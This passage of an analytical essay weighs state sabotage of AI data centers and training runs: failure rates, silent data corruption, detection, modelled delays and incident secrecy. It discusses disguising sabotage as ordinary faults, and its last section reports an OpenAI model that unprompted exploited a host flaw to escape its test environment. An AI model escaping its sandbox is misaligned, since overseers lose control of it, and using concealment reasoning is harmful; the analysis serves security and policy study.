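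Large losses are much harder to replace. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that researchers at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government, found that many critical data center parts come mostly or only from China, and that many have waiting lists of several years. The researchers claim that one kind of attack could cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year, but they withheld the details, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

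The researchers also expect China to quietly slow deliveries of replacement parts if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence. A supplier can do this without breaking into anything, and the customer cannot easily tell it from an ordinary shortage.

Spare data centers would help, but they are scarce. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), about 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026.

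A company that spreads its work over several sites may be able to continue after losing one. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models on chips in several data centers at once, according to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind, the company's research division, later trained a model across four regions of the United States. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model and periodically exchanges updates with the others, so the rest can continue if one stops.

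*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the paper behind this work, includes a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year. If all the chips have to stop whenever one fails, they spend only 18% of their time on useful work, compared with 86% if they are divided into 16 units. Google DeepMind also trained a real model across four regions, but it was small by the standards of leading models, so the test does not establish that the largest runs could work this way.

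Companies are also still building very large single sites. Amazon built one in Indiana for the AI company Anthropic that has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, according to Help Net Security.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that developers may eventually stop needing big data centers to make progress, which would weaken MAIM. This also creates a danger, because if AI projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival relying on MAIM could threaten only missile strikes.

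### Failures every few minutes

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run at Meta on about 32,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. The run had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At that rate, an average server would cause about 0.84 interruptions a year (2.3 × 365 ÷ 1,000), more than eight times the highest normal failure rate at Natanz. The comparison is rough, because a broken centrifuge needed replacing and some of the servers only needed restarting. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on a run with 100,000 GPUs.

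Companies have had to learn to recover quickly from failures. In a conventional run of that size, every chip stops for about ten minutes after each failure, which leaves 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training. Meta's newer method restarts only the affected part and raises the share to 80%. Google's system lost tens of seconds to each interruption while training Gemini 2.5. ByteDance kept a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs productive up to 97% of the time.

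Less experienced operators can be much worse at handling failures. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a training run on 504 GPUs, repeated automatic restarts resumed training in only 4 of 12 cases. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, and an older Meta model whose developers spent 56% of the training time dealing with failures. But a state that feared a breakthrough would want to attack the leading projects, which tend to recover best.

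Frequent failures make sabotage easier to disguise, as they did at Natanz. They also make it less effective, because a system that recovers from accidents can often recover from sabotage too. Wan and colleagues explain that ByteDance would rather remove suspect machines quickly than find the exact cause of a failure. It may remove a group of eight when only one or two are faulty. Such a company could undo sabotage without learning that it had happened, so the attacker would have caused little delay and sent no message.

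An unusual pattern of failures would be easier to notice. Salpekar and colleagues list the causes of 678 interruptions, and only two came from the cooling system, so the overheating chips in the Southland example would stand out. ByteDance's monitoring detects an overheating GPU within ten seconds. Southland's engineers would still have to find out whether anyone had caused the problem.

### A crash and a hidden error

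Developers regularly save copies of a model during training. Google's *What happens when one machine dies* explains that a crash normally sets training back by the time needed to restart, plus all the work done since the last copy.

Suppose a training run should take 90 days and the company saves its progress every hour. Each crash would lose at most an hour of work, plus about ten minutes to restart if the run is as large as Meta's. If saboteurs caused an extra crash every day, the company would lose at most 105 hours (90 × 70 minutes), or a little over four days. Saving at every step, as ByteDance can, would reduce the loss to about 15 hours.

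Now suppose something starts to falsify the calculations on day 20 and nobody notices until day 50. Every copy saved in between may contain the error, so the company may have to go back to day 20 and repeat 30 days of work. If an audit takes another week, the run ends on day 127 instead of day 90. If investigators cannot establish when the error began, the company may start over and finish on day 147.

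These are upper limits, since a small error may do no harm and engineers may be able to repair the model. Even so, one hidden error like those fast16 caused could delay a project far longer than 90 crashes would. It would still take five delays of 37 days to reach the six months that Delaney used as his threshold for a serious attack, and each would require an error that went unnoticed for a month.

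Hidden errors also happen by accident. Chips occasionally give wrong results without warning, a fault engineers call silent data corruption. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored training at ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents. At that rate, a run with 10,000 GPUs would have about one incident every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible training failure.

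Lei and colleagues also tested eight machines that had produced such errors. The manufacturer's diagnostic software identified two of them, while the new monitoring identified all eight. The monitoring slowed training by less than 1% in normal use.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that silent data corruption can look like harmless noise but also disrupt training. In its experiments on small models, repeating the latest training step after a suspicious result limited the damage.

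Google used a similar method on a much larger scale. On earlier runs, its engineers could need many hours to find a machine that was corrupting results. During Gemini 2.5's training, its system immediately repeated any suspicious step and usually identified the faulty chips within a few minutes. It repeated about 0.25% of all steps and found real corruption in 6% of those, or about one in every 6,700 steps overall. At Meta, tracing such faults still took several hours to several days.

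If leading companies can find most hidden errors this quickly, the 30-day loss in the example should be rare. But these studies were about accidental faults, so they do not show how well the same checks would catch deliberate interference.

Developers have another chance to notice sabotage when they test the model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker, and describes sabotage as fairly easy to detect with benchmarks. A benchmark can show that a model is worse than hoped, but to detect sabotage developers also need to know how good it should have been. If they blame their own design, they may abandon a sound idea, as in Vićić and colleagues' model of clandestine distortion. This mistake is less likely in AI than in a nuclear program, because an AI company can repeat a small experiment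 many times on different machines.

### How long a physical attack would delay AI

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how far physical attacks on computing would delay American or Chinese progress toward superintelligence. It sets a target for the computing power needed, adjusts for improvements in software, and forecasts when each country would reach the target. It then removes chips from the forecast and calculates how much later each country would get there. The forecast gives China about 9% of the world's AI computing by the time of an attack. The model assumes that the victim keeps investing and tries to keep racing despite the damage.

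The overall estimate was a delay of roughly one to five years. Destroying existing chips had surprisingly little effect, even when the attacker destroyed 90% of them, because factories kept delivering more. Suppose a country has 100 chips and is on track to double its total every year. An attack destroys 90, but 100 more still arrive the next year and 200 the year after. The country has 110 chips after one year instead of 200, which puts it about ten months behind, and 310 after two years instead of 400, which puts it only about four months behind.

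Attacks on chip factories caused a much longer delay, but they worked best early, when there would be the least evidence that AI was dangerous. In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of at most three years, and even that would require hitting dozens of sites.

The victim could also cancel much of the delay by pooling its surviving chips. In the model, the government gives 90% of them to the leading company, which uses them only for AI research. Suppose the leading company has 20 of the country's 100 chips, and an attack destroys 80% of every owner's chips. The company is left with 4, but pooling gives it 18 (90% of the remaining 20), almost as many as before. In the model, pooling nearly neutralized a combined attack on data centers and factories. After a milder attack, pooling could leave the leading company with more chips than if nobody had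 attacked.

These results depend on forecasts of chip production and of how much AI will speed up its own development. The model also leaves out covert sabotage, and its author says nobody knows how well such methods would work.

If destroying most of a country's chips delays it by a few years at best, secretly damaging some of the chips at one site would hardly slow the country down, though it could hurt one company. The most effective attacks in the model destroyed new chips month after month. A saboteur who tried this would struggle to pass the losses off as accidents.

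Covert sabotage would have two advantages that the model does not include. It could waste researchers' time and spoil their results without destroying any chips, and a government unaware of the sabotage would have no reason to pool the country's computing power. But sabotage could cause a long delay only if the errors it introduced repeatedly escaped detection.

### Who would find out

Iran's enemies could see from IAEA reports how many centrifuges it had removed from Natanz. Nobody publishes comparable figures for an AI company, so saboteurs would need spies to learn whether an attack had worked.

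The company's own government might not know about the attack either. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, most AI companies do not have to report security incidents. OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, with no connection to a foreign government. The American Security Project says that operators rarely report physical intrusions and no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on data centers.

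How long an attack stayed secret would depend partly on what it damaged. Outsiders do not usually know the schedule of a training run, so a company could lose a month without having to explain it. An attack would be harder to hide at a data center that also serves customers. The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf disrupted banks and delivery apps, and sabotage that caused a similar outage would be just as noticeable. Foreign customers might ask their own governments to investigate, and those governments would have no reason to help the attacker and the victim keep it quiet.

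Even a problem confined to a training run can involve many people. Five organizations, including a chip company and a data storage company, worked on the run described in *From Detection to Recovery*. The paper found that monitoring by a single team was not enough to identify the cause of problems on that scale. An investigation of suspected sabotage would probably need outsiders too, and any of them could leak it.

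Investors would also want to know why a promised model was late. The company might blame a foreign state rather than admit a mistake, or it might keep quiet for fear that customers would doubt its security. Either way, its decision would depend more on its business interests than on the risk of war.

Secrecy may not prevent escalation, because a company might discover the attack and announce it before its government had decided how to respond. The announcement would not necessarily expose the attacker, since cyberattacks leave less evidence of who carried them out than physical strikes do. The government could then face demands to respond while it still only suspected who was responsible.

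If a company told no one it had been sabotaged, the sabotage would stay secret without the collusion between governments that Carson describes. But the company's government would not know to warn other companies or tell the attacker to stop.

### Evidence of real sabotage

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a state sabotaging a leading AI training run. The closest report comes from Gladstone AI, whose researchers heard about an attack on a component of a large American AI data center. The attack failed, but success would have shut down the whole site for months. Perrigo's account names neither the company nor the attacker, so readers can't tell whether a state was responsible.

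Other incidents are less similar. In 2024 hackers associated with Ukraine's security service claimed to have virtually destroyed a data center that served Russian military, energy and telecommunications organizations, according to American Security Project. They claimed the attack openly, during wartime, and it was not aimed at AI training. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher tampered with DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025 so that users could get around its safety rules, which was subversion by one person rather than sabotage by a state.

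The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no attack has happened, since companies can keep incidents private and fast16 went unexplained for two decades. But states may also have had little reason to try. Banerjee and Aarne think sabotage is unlikely at current AI capabilities, because they see no urgent race to AGI between the United States and China and do not think AI is yet essential to developing weapons. They expect sabotage to become more likely as AI becomes more important to military power. If they are right, the lack of known attacks so far is also weak evidence of what states would do in an urgent race.

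### AI in attack and defense

By 2026, AI models could find and exploit software flaws with little human help. Perrigo describes an earlier test in which an OpenAI model had to retrieve text from a program that would not start. Without being told to, the model found a flaw in the machine it was running on and used it to break out of its test environment. It then retrieved the text.

AI makes it easier to break into computer networks, so more governments and criminals may be able to do it, and a victim would have more suspects to consider. Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned AI agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. After an unexplained failure, a company might have to investigate whether its own AI was responsible.

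To succeed, an attacker must hide the damage as well as break in. AI can help defenders uncover the damage, as it helped researchers decipher fast16. Developers can also use AI to find and repair flaws before an attacker exploits them.

Better defenses could lead an attacker to strike sooner. If an attacker's hidden access has an 80% chance of surviving each year, it has about a 51% chance of surviving three years (0.8³). If AI helps defenders reduce the yearly chance to 40%, the three-year chance falls to about 6%. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, an attacker who expects to lose a capability has more reason to use it early. A government that had planned to wait for clear evidence of an intelligence recursion might therefore attack on weaker evidence.

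AI may still help the leading companies more than their attackers. The project a rival most wants to slow down is likely to have better AI than the rival, and it can use that AI to protect itself. But it has to be willing to pay for protection, and IAPS expects private companies to spend too little on security because they do not bear the full cost of a breach.
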